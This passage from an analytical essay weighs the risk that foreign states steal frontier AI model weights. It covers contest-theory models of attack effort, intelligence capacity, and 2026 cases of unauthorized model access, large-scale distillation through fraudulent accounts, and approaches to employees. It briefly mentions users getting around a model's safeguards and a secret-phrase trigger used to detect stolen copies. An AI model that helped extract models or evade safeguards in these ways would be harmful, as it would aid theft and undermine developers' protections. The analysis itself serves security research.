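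A state without the resources to apply such a method could still sell it or pass it to a state that has them. A method's value also depends on how long it stays useful and secret, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. This can be weeks or years, and it ends when a better method replaces the old one or others discover it independently. A sole leader's methods probably last longer, because no other company has matched its results. If three labs have equally good models, each has found methods that work about as well, and there are more places for them to leak from. Exclusivity therefore adds to the value of a leader's methods as well as its weights.

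Stolen weights also go out of date. Each year recently, better algorithms have tripled the effect of a given amount of computing, and frontier developers have increased the amount they use for training about fivefold. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly fifteenfold a year, or nearly fourfold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The leader will soon have a better model than the stolen one, and the thief can keep up only by stealing again or improving its copy.

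### Cheaper ways to catch up

A state will also compare theft with what it can get without breaking in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that distillation lets a copier target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask the model. Chinese companies have used this method on a large scale. ChinaTalk says a follower can also learn from what the leaders publish, and can buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of their original price. It estimates that without any of this help, China would be about 13 or 14 months behind.

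Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic, which competes with these labs, says they are close to the frontier because of large-scale distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model's reasoning a good start but argues that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

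The dispute affects what a theft is worth. If distillation provides half a year of progress, blocking it would leave China further behind, with more to gain from stealing the weights. If Beren is right, blocking it would change little. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If American companies do block distillation, their weights could therefore become a more valuable target.

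Open-weight models limit what any thief can gain by stealing a model, including states without a strong AI industry. Russia, for instance, can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the frontier. If it stole an American lab's model, it would gain the difference between that model and the free one, which on Epoch's average is about four months of progress in general ability. Russia also would not need to steal a model just to get one that complies with dangerous requests. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models hardly impeded its cyber tests.

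These alternatives work much less well for models that developers keep to themselves. Distilling a model requires access to its answers, and open models follow the best released models. An internal model may be the only kind for which a state has no easier option than theft.

### The cost of being found out

A developer that discovers a theft can fix the security flaw, warn others and release a better model sooner, so the state has to hide its copy as well as the theft. A developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a copy. To avoid detection, the state could restrict the model to a few secret offices, but it would then give up most of the commercial value, and its own AI companies could not build on the copy. Sharing the model with dozens of companies would make a leak much more likely.

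China would also have reason to be cautious because the American government could respond to a theft by cutting off more of its supply of American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, those chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

A sole leader's model is attractive to a foreign state partly because no other company has its capabilities, but this also makes a stolen copy harder to use openly, which gives the leader a small advantage. If the state suddenly shows one of those capabilities, investigators know which company to examine first. They wouldn't know this if three companies had the capability, and the state could more easily claim to have developed it independently.

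### Models that would be worth more

All these limits would matter less for a model that made AI research much faster. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of the leader's research while a rival six months behind continues at the old speed. After six months, the leader has made a year's progress at the old speed and the rival half a year's, so the gap has grown from six months to twelve. Stealing the model would keep the gap from growing as much, and the benefit would continue after the copy was out of date, because the rival would have used it to build something better.

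A stolen model would probably help the rival less than it helps the leader. A model can write code and suggest experiments, but running the experiments takes computing power, and the leader has much more. The leader would also have refined its methods for getting good work out of the model, which the rival might not have.

A model like this would be worth stealing whether one lab had it or three, because a state without it would be falling behind in either case. But it could also create a sole leader among labs that had been close, since the first lab to have one would pull away from its domestic rivals too.

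A model would also be worth more to a state if it were unusually good at attacking computer systems, and exclusivity matters more for this ability. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If several companies have a model that finds hidden flaws, more defenders can use one to find and repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. More flaws remain unrepaired if only one company has such a model and restricts access, and a state that stole it could exploit those flaws or repair its own systems before anyone else. Its best targets would be third countries, because the leader's own country could also use the model to defend itself.

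This kind of exclusivity may not last. The two models behind some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both date from April 2026. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models exploited a known flaw to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. Anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3, so this ability would no longer be limited to a few closed models.

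### When a theft could be decisive

A theft would be decisive if it gave the thief an advantage that its opponents could not undo in time. Stealing a general-purpose model already on sale would almost certainly not be decisive today. China would get a model perhaps half a year ahead of its own, but the United States would still have the original, and soon its successor, and the gap in computing power would remain. Theft alone cannot put a state ahead of the developer it robs, because the developer still has the same model.

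A stolen model may sometimes be valuable to a state even if it only brings the state level with the leader. If the leader's research were accelerating so quickly that a follower would soon have no chance of catching up, a theft could keep the follower in the race. The follower would need enough computing power to use the model, and probably the leader's methods as well as the model's weights. It would also have to act before the leader had used the model to produce a much better one.

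A stolen cyber model could be decisive in a particular war or crisis. A state that used it to break into an opponent's communications might need the advantage for only a few weeks, so it would matter little that the copy would be out of date within a year. The benefit would be smaller if the opponent had already fixed many of the security flaws the model could exploit, and fewer would be fixed if a sole leader had kept such a model secret from defenders.

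## How attack effort grows with the value of the target

A more valuable model should attract a heavier attack, but RAND's scale does not show how fast effort rises with value. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competition for a prize, can provide a rate. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies it to elections, lawsuits and lobbying, where spending improves a side's chance of winning but cannot be recovered, whatever the result. The calculations below treat the theft of a model in the same way, using arbitrary units and hypothetical numbers for illustration only.

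### One attacker and one target

Suppose a developer spends *d* on defence, and a foreign service that values a successful theft at *V* spends *a* on the attack. In the simplest model of such a contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, the attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Equal spending gives even odds, and an attacker who spends three times as much as the defender succeeds three times in four. The attacker pays *a* whether or not it succeeds, so its expected gain is *V* × *a*/(*a* + *d*) − *a*.

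One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by d/(a + d)², which is worth Vd/(a + d)² to the attacker. It should keep spending until that amount falls to 1, the cost of the unit. At that point (a + d)² = Vd, so the best effort is

a = √(Vd) − d

and the chance of success is 1 − √(d/V). If d is at least as large as V, an attack doesn't pay.

| Prize (V) | Defence (d) | Attack effort (a) | Chance of theft |
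|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

If the odds start even and the prize quadruples while the defence stays the same, the attacker triples its effort and succeeds three times in four. The developer can restore even odds only by quadrupling its defence as well. The odds depend only on the ratio of defence to prize, d/V, so the developer must raise its defence in proportion to the prize to keep them steady.

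Better defence can also draw a larger attack. When the developer raises its defence from 25 to 100, the attacker's effort rises from 75 to 100, even though the theft becomes less likely. In this model, effort rises until defence reaches a quarter of the prize's value, then falls. A leader that improved its security could therefore see more attempts and wrongly conclude that the improvement had failed.

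Extra defence always lowers the odds of a successful attack in the Tullock model, but it can backfire in other models. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a different formula, under which extra defence may, over some range, provoke so much extra attack that the defender's expected loss rises. Full deterrence may be impractical for a very vulnerable system, and a smaller investment may make the attacker try harder.

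### How much depends on the formula

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical foundations of contest formulas into four types, and the Tullock form can be derived from all four. The Tullock form is therefore a reasonable starting point, though these derivations don't show that break-ins follow it.

The proportional rule holds for any formula in which the odds depend only on the ratio of attack to defence, provided every unit of effort costs the same. If V and d both quadruple, the attacker has the same problem with every number four times as large, so it quadruples its effort and gets the same odds.

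Other formulas base the odds on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Corchón finds some of these awkward because the odds then depend on whether effort is measured in dollars or cents. Under one formula, from Jack Hirshleifer, an attacker that thinks the prize worth pursuing will outspend the defender by the same margin however much the defender spends. More defence therefore doesn't lower the attacker's odds until it is enough to drive the attacker away, which for a large prize takes spending nearly equal to the prize's value. The cost of security still grows with the value of the model, but a developer that pays only half of it gets no benefit.

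### Three labs instead of one

Suppose instead that three near-peer labs each spend d on separate defences, and that one theft gives the attacker everything it wants. If the attacker spends a on each lab, all three attacks fail with probability (d/(a + d))³. Its best effort per lab satisfies (a + d)⁴ = Vd³, which makes its chance of at least one theft 1 − (d/V)^(3/4).

| Arrangement | Prize | Effort per target | Total effort | Chance of at least one theft |
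|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole leader, defence of 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Three labs, defence of 25 each | 100 | about 10 | about 31 | 0.65 |
| Three labs, defence of 25 each | 50 | about 5 | about 14 | 0.41 |
| Sole leader, pooled defence of 75 | 100 | about 12 | about 12 | 0.13 |
| Sole leader, pooled defence of 75 | 300 | 75 | 75 | 0.50 |

When the prize is 100, each of the three labs faces less than half the effort that a sole leader with the same defence would face. Each lab's chance of losing its model is 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the sole leader, which would have to double its defence to be equally safe. But the attacker puts more total effort into the three labs than into the sole leader, and is more likely to steal a model.

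A capability that three labs share may be a smaller prize. If the prize falls to 50, the chance of at least one theft falls to 0.41. That chance equals the sole leader's risk of theft when the prize is about 63, so the prize has to shrink by more than a third before three labs protect the country better than one. It may not shrink that much for a government that mainly wants to catch up with the United States.

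Pooling the three labs' defences makes a much larger difference. At a prize of 100, a sole leader with a defence of 75 loses its model only 13% of the time. If the leader's prize tripled, it would face seven times the effort that each near-peer faces at a prize of 100, but its chance of losing its model would be 50%, still below the 65% chance that at least one of the three near-peers loses theirs. The leader's prize would have to reach 600 before the two risks were equal. A sole leader can therefore draw much heavier attacks and still be safer for its country than three near-peers.

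This applies to a merger or a national project that combines the labs' security resources. A private company doesn't gain its rivals' security budgets when they fall behind, so its position is closer to the first row of the table.

Pooling also helps less if the attacker has several independent routes in. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights and warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect against the others. A service can recruit staff in one operation against a developer and exploit software flaws in another. If the merged project had to divide its defence of 75 equally among three independent routes, the chance of a theft would rise back to 0.65.

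Near-peers may also defend themselves unequally. If one of the three labs doubles its defence to 50 while the prize is 100, the attacker does best to ignore it and direct an effort of about 15 at each of the others. No real lab could count on being ignored, but a near-peer with a stronger defence can divert attacks to its rivals. A sole leader with a defence of 50 would still face an effort of about 21. The country gains little when attacks are diverted, since the chance of at least one theft falls only from 0.65 to 0.60.

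### Spreading effort or concentrating it

The calculation assumes that the attacker spreads its effort evenly, because the first units of effort on each lab gain the most. People often concentrate on one target instead. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested this with 96 students playing as attackers and defenders of four targets. An attacker needed to win only one target, so a defender had to hold all four.

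In the Tullock version of the game, the attacker should have spread its effort over all four targets. Students did this less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that putting everything into one target feels natural when one success is enough. An intelligence service might also concentrate its effort, because one well-prepared team may achieve more than three under-resourced ones.

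The experiment supports the link between prize and effort. In the Tullock version, theory predicted that doubling the prize would raise attack effort by about two-thirds. Attackers did spend more and win more often when the prize was larger. Both sides spent more than predicted, but defenders spent less when attackers valued the prize more. A developer might also cut back on security if it thought a determined state would get in anyway. But the behaviour of students playing for small sums is weak evidence about intelligence services, and a developer usually has to build its defences before it knows how heavy the attack will be.

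If a service chose one of three labs at random and ignored the others, it would spend as much as it would against a sole leader, with the same chance of success. For a prize worth 100, it would spend 25 and succeed half the time. Each lab's risk would be about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a sole leader, but the country would be no safer.

Defending many labs is harder still. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender gains nothing on balance, even if it has an advantage at each one.

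### When the attacker has a fixed budget

The attacker in the Tullock model can buy any amount of effort at a constant price per unit. An intelligence service has an annual budget and a limited number of trained people, so in the short run it can attack one target harder only by putting less effort into another.

Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide fixed forces among several contests, describe this limit better. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves a version in which the attacker needs only one breach to win and budgets are fixed on average. If the attacker's budget is Y and a single defender has at least nY to protect n targets, the chance of a breach is nY divided by twice the defender's budget. The attacker does best by putting everything into one target chosen at random.

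If an intelligence service has an attack budget of 25, a sole leader with a defence of 25 is robbed half the time, and so are three labs with a combined defence of 75, if they coordinate it. A sole leader with the whole 75 is robbed only about 17% of the time. Pooling defence therefore still helps, but the model's value no longer matters, because a service that is already using its whole budget can't try harder to steal a better model.

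A real intelligence service falls between the two models because it can take people and money from other targets. Its total capacity and how easily it can reassign specialists determine how much harder it can attack an AI company.

### How much capacity China has

Public estimates of the size of China's intelligence services vary widely. Paladini (2016) cites French sources from 2005 that gave the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, about 7,000 employees and 50,000 undercover operatives. The encyclopedia article *Ministry of State Security (China)* lists an estimate of 110,000 staff by the researcher Alex Joske. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) reports an estimate of 800,000, compared with about 480,000 for the Soviet KGB at its height. However, the 800,000 figure comes from the historian Calder Walton, who cites an anonymous FBI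 official.

Another common figure is 600,000. A November 2026 article in Mint cites it as a European intelligence agency's estimate of how many people do intelligence and security work for the Chinese state. The EurAsian Times' *Forget CIA, MI5 Or Mossad* quotes Jim Lewis giving the same number as a possible total for the ministry alone.

These totals don't show how many people could attack a foreign AI company. Greitens stresses that the ministry has had a domestic focus from the start, with bureaus down to the county level and work that includes watching foreigners and dissidents inside China. The staff totals can also miss people who matter, because private contractors and hackers often work alongside Chinese agencies. Peter Mattis told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2016 that the intelligence services did not run most of China's acquisition of foreign science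 and technology.

Estimates of cyber staff are more relevant but no more certain. In 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. RAND cites him as implying a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers. According to The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’*, Wray was asking for more money at the time, including funding for 192 new cyber positions, so he had a reason to choose a striking comparison.

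Even so, an OC5 operation with 1,000 people would take less than 1% of a workforce that size. China would run short of the right specialists long before it ran short of staff. Mint describes Chinese intelligence as historically stronger in scale than in sophistication, with sloppy methods that have exposed many of its agents. The public estimates don't measure how many people could mount a first-rate attack on a well-defended AI company, and that number could be tiny compared with any of these totals.

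Money limits these operations less. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An OC5 operation at RAND's upper limit of $1 billion would cost $250 million a year if it lasted four years, or about 7% of that budget. A state with similar resources could afford a few such operations at once, but about 15 would use up the budget.

### How quickly a service can change direction

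Western agencies' turn towards China gives some idea of how fast an intelligence service can move its resources. An analyst told Defense One (2021) that American intelligence agencies had increased their China-related spending by 20% in their 2021 budget. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) recounts that the director of national intelligence called China an "unparalleled priority" in 2023. William Burns, then head of the CIA, wrote in an article quoted by Business Insider that the share of the agency's budget devoted to China had more than doubled in two years. The agency also had to recruit and train more Mandarin speakers. Burns later said that the China budget had tripled, to 20% of the total, according to NTD's *CIA Triples China-focused Budget to Counter Cyber Threat* (2025).

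The CIA therefore needed years to shift a large part of its work, even to a target that American leaders had made their top priority. Chinese services may move faster or slower, and attacking one company is a much smaller job than covering a whole country. A service could probably staff one extra operation within months by taking people off other work, but recruiting new specialists and human sources would take longer.

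So attack effort is likely to follow a lasting lead more closely than a brief one. If one company stays well ahead for two years, the service has time to hire and train people to target it, and the Tullock model becomes a better guide to how much effort the service will make.

An intelligence service will still need the same specialists for other targets. Gregory Allen, who used to oversee AI strategy at the US Defense Department, says in International Business Times' *China's Estimated 600,000-Strong Spy Machine Targets Chips and AI* that Chinese spies are as interested in semiconductor technology as in stealth fighters. A service that treats chips, aircraft and AI models as top priorities can't assign all its best people to any one of them.

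### Reusable tools and a ceiling on effort

States can often attack more cheaply than in the Tullock model. They reuse tools, infrastructure and access from one operation in others, so the added cost of another attack is, according to RAND, much lower than the cost of building the capability from nothing. In the model, halving the cost of each unit of effort has the same effect on the odds as doubling the prize. With a prize of 100 and a defence of 25, halving the cost would raise the chance of theft from 0.50 to 0.65.

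An intelligence service gains less from reusing earlier work against a sole leader with unusual defences, because it must prepare more of the attack specifically for that target. The most advanced operations already involve such tailored work.

Extra effort against one company may also become less useful beyond some point. A company has only so many employees to recruit and so many systems to attack, and each further attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. Suppose a service can make good use of no more than 50 units of effort. A defence of 50 would then keep the chance of theft at or below one half however valuable the model became, and a defence of 100 would keep it at or below one third. Once attackers reached that ceiling, the leader would no longer have to increase its security in proportion to the model's value.

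There is no public estimate of the most a state would spend on an attack. RAND's $1 billion figure is for the top class of operations it considered, and a state could spend more. But a campaign costing billions, like the one Aschenbrenner predicted, might include many overlapping operations and still do little more damage to any one lab than a smaller, better-run attack.

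## Attempts on leading AI developers in 2026

If attack effort follows the value of the target, it should rise when one developer's model pulls ahead. The closest test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not make it generally available. It was the first model to complete one of the simulated network attacks that AISI uses to measure cyber ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched that result in May.

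For about a month, Anthropic therefore seems to have been the sole leader in a skill that intelligence services badly want. Under both views, attacks on it should have been heavier during that month. After OpenAI caught up, attacks on Anthropic should have eased if being the sole leader attracts them, and continued if intelligence services match their effort to a developer's capability.

A month is very short for such a test, since even moving trained staff from one target to another can take longer. GPT-5.5 also dates from April, so Mythos may have had an equal before AISI's result made this public. Only efforts that need fewer resources, such as attempts to use the model without permission or to distil it, could change within weeks.

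### Uninvited users

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 selected partners (Tech Brew, 2026) through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Members of a private Discord group also got access on the day of the announcement, and they were still using the model when Bloomberg reported on them two weeks later.

One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, also helped the group. Its members collect information about unreleased models. They used Mythos for harmless tasks, not attacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's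 systems, and The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

The group could use the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut its members out.

Nothing public connects the group with a foreign government, so the episode is poor evidence of what intelligence services want. It is better evidence of how much effort they would need. If a few enthusiasts could use Anthropic's most restricted model on its first day, a state that only wanted to try the model would not have needed an OC5 operation. Keeping a copy would still have required stealing the weights, which is much harder.

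The public record of such attempts may also be incomplete. The public learned of this episode because the group talked to Bloomberg, and an intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet.

In June, Semafor reported that US officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. This was reportedly one reason the White House had ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and its newly released public version, Fable 5, to American citizens. Anthropic responded to the order by withdrawing both models from the market. Semafor's report relied on one unnamed source, and it was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had got in or how the White House had found out.

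Anthropic, the White House and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did not immediately respond to Semafor's questions. Sacks publicly gave another reason for the order, saying that the government had been warned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Both explanations could be true, since Semafor's source described the suspected access as only part of the reason.

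If the source was right, this is the closest recorded case to a foreign state targeting a sole leader's model. But "China-linked" could describe a company or a criminal gang as well as an intelligence service, and Semafor reported access, not theft. The date of the intrusion is also unknown, which matters because Mythos had no known equal in April but GPT-5.5 had matched its test result by June.

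The order may have made Mythos a more attractive target, because it sent a signal like the one Davidson and Hadshar expect from a national project.

### Reactions in China

Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August, Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos, which they could not obtain and feared the United States might turn into a cyber weapon. OpenAI had matched the first version of Mythos three months earlier, but their worry still centred on Anthropic's model. Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5 by then, so the officials may have had good reason to single it out. They may also have been slow to notice that Mythos had competition. If so, a leader could keep attracting attention for some time after its rivals catch up.

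The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more even-handed in September. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator, he named both Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. His view of which models matter carries more weight than most because of his position. He treated the danger as coming from a type of model that two companies already had, which fits near-peer conditions.

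However, Chen was writing about what the models could do to China, and he did not say that China should acquire them. The cyber threat was one of six AI risks on his list, and he gave no example of an attack using either model. He also warned, according to Mint, that advances in AI threaten China's "political security, system security and ideological security". A government that fears a model has a defensive reason to want a copy, but a published article is unlikely to reveal whether the ministry has acted on that reason.

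ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an April piece from Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, which argued that once American companies stop selling their best models, competing labs that trail them will be unable to distil those models and will struggle even to learn how they work. The piece was about business, but a state that wanted Mythos faced the same problem and had more reason to consider breaking in.

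### Distillation of four developers' models

Attempts to copy models through the services that sell access to them are much better documented than attempts to break in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

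The numbers reported in September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published the same month, lists six Chinese companies that had drawn on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok.

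| Chinese company | American models it used, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's February count | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
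| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | over 13 million | no total given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Claude, GPT | none reported | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | none reported | none reported |
| Xiaomi | not listed | none reported | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic's September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. This is only a rough guide to growth, because the counts cover periods of different lengths and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the campaigns. Its second count for Alibaba exceeds the first by 122 million, although the two periods overlap by five weeks. Either Alibaba made far more exchanges after early June or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier activity.

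This increase can't show whether losing a lead reduces attacks. Most of it came after GPT-5.5 had ended the lead held by Mythos Preview's developer. But Alibaba was distilling Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were on general sale and already had close rivals.

The spread across four developers is more informative. Each of the six companies on the agencies' list used models from at least two American developers, and two used models from all four. One would expect this when the leading developers are near-peers and a copier can learn something useful from any of them. If only Claude had been worth copying, the companies would have had little reason to distill Grok.

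The agencies say the Chinese companies tried to copy the best capabilities of each American model. According to Anthropic, the February campaigns concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities, including coding and using software tools. An attacker may therefore gain enough from a second theft to target several developers, even when they are nearly level overall.

The agencies' list is less reliable on dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the first versions of both had come out. Being on the list also doesn't prove that a model was at the frontier. Moonshot's sources included GPT-3, which was years out of date, and a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

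### The newest model or the easiest

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits the view that attackers shift their effort toward more capable models.

This shift is limited evidence that an intelligence service would follow the frontier from one company to another. MiniMax was already targeting Anthropic and only moved from one Claude model to another. Anthropic did not report that total traffic grew, and more than half of it stayed with the older models. MiniMax also had to do little more than send its questions to a different model, while an intelligence service switching companies would need new access and perhaps new agents.

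Other campaigns did not target the best model available. Alibaba's campaign ran until July but targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even though Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 in June. Fable 5's temporary withdrawal and its stronger safeguards may each help to explain this.

Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic says its defences degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to another American developer's leading model, and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

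Zhipu's switch is the clearest recorded example from 2026 of a developer's better defences diverting an attack to a near-peer. But Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work better than its rivals'.

Fable 5 had strong safeguards, but the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's description of the campaign mainly mentions Opus, so the agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

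Anthropic had not observed any attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Its most exclusive models therefore attracted the least recorded distillation effort, although a sole leader might be expected to attract the most. The most likely reason is that the public could not use them, and the huge number of questions needed for distillation would be hard to hide among those of a few dozen vetted partners. The companies that gave up on Mythos, or never tried to distil it, had other models to copy, so their choices are weak evidence of what an intelligence service able to break in would do.

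### Whether the Chinese state was behind it

Companies with their own products to improve carried out most of these campaigns. The American agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about them. Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination, according to Fox News. Both statements can be true, because a government can know about a campaign and welcome the results without choosing its targets. Google did attribute some of the activity against Gemini to state-aligned groups as well as to private companies.

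The campaigns show which American models Chinese engineers found useful, but they are only indirect evidence of which developer the Ministry of State Security would attack first. A company looks for the cheapest way to improve its next model, while a state may care more about denying an opponent an advantage, or about one military use, and can accept costs that no business would.

The companies' reports also can't show whether the leading developer attracted more attempts than the others. In the same month that Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of systematic distillation in a memo to a House of Representatives committee. The Anthropic and Google figures don't measure relative interest in Claude and Gemini, because the companies may not have counted the same things and neither figure estimates all the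 attempts against that company. A developer that looks harder for attempts or publishes more about them will also seem to be attacked more.

Anthropic also caught operators who appeared to work for states, but they were using Claude against other targets. One Russian-speaking group, whose methods Anthropic considered consistent with those of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. These included government ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic does not mention AI developers among the kinds of target it describes.

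One group's targets aren't enough to infer those of a whole intelligence service, especially one serving a country at war. But the case shows that a service can benefit greatly from a frontier model by posing as a customer. As long as that works, stealing the weights is less urgent.

### Approaches to employees

Foreign services can also recruit people, and public evidence of this has grown quickly. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that foreign spies were targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, and described threats from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

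A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected attempts to seduce or befriend employees for information had nearly doubled in a year, and many involved staff in the AI division. In one case, a woman approached an engineer at a New York gym and claimed to come from a town near his. She turned up near his hotel the next day, and Google's security staff later told him she was most likely a spy. These details come from Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian account of the investigation.

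The rise at Google is much steeper than the general trend. American companies and universities with security clearances experienced about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, an increase of about 7%. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of approach, and the one for Google is a single employee's description. Even so, interest in AI staff appears to be growing faster than espionage against American technology as a whole.

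Google was not the sole leader when this happened, so a developer evidently doesn't have to be alone at the frontier to attract spies. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether Google would have attracted more if it had been alone. Google is also very large and has an experienced security team, so it may notice approaches that a younger company would miss.

The known cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are less clearly the work of foreign states. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a meeting room that executives used. His computer reportedly held recordings of dozens of meetings, including one with representatives of a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he was working for a foreign state.

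Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and resigned in September, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his opinion but no evidence that others could use to check it. Coxon was also arguing for stricter vetting of staff, and his claim doesn't distinguish between the two companies.

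The developers have responded by hiring specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, as saying that big technology companies are now targeted "in the same way" as countries.

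Anthropic's hiring more than doubled in the year it briefly led alone in cyber ability, but this is weak evidence that the lead brought more attacks. The company was growing quickly anyway, and it could have been preparing for attacks it expected but had not yet seen. OpenAI was recruiting the same kind of people, although it had not had the same lead.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

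By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights, though other losses had been confirmed. A Google employee with ties to China took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data-centre network. The files could help a rival build or run models but did not contain a model. In March 2026, according to ChinaTalk's translations, Anthropic accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of its programming tool Claude Code, so foreign services could obtain them without an attack.

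The most prominent espionage allegation of the autumn concerns a business associate of Jensen Huang at the chip company Nvidia, not a developer of frontier models. China denies the allegation.

The lack of a confirmed theft doesn't show how much effort any state has put into stealing from a leader. A theft could have gone unnoticed, and a developer that discovered one would have reasons to keep it secret, as would a government that wanted to watch what the thief did next.

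## Espionage against other dominant projects and firms

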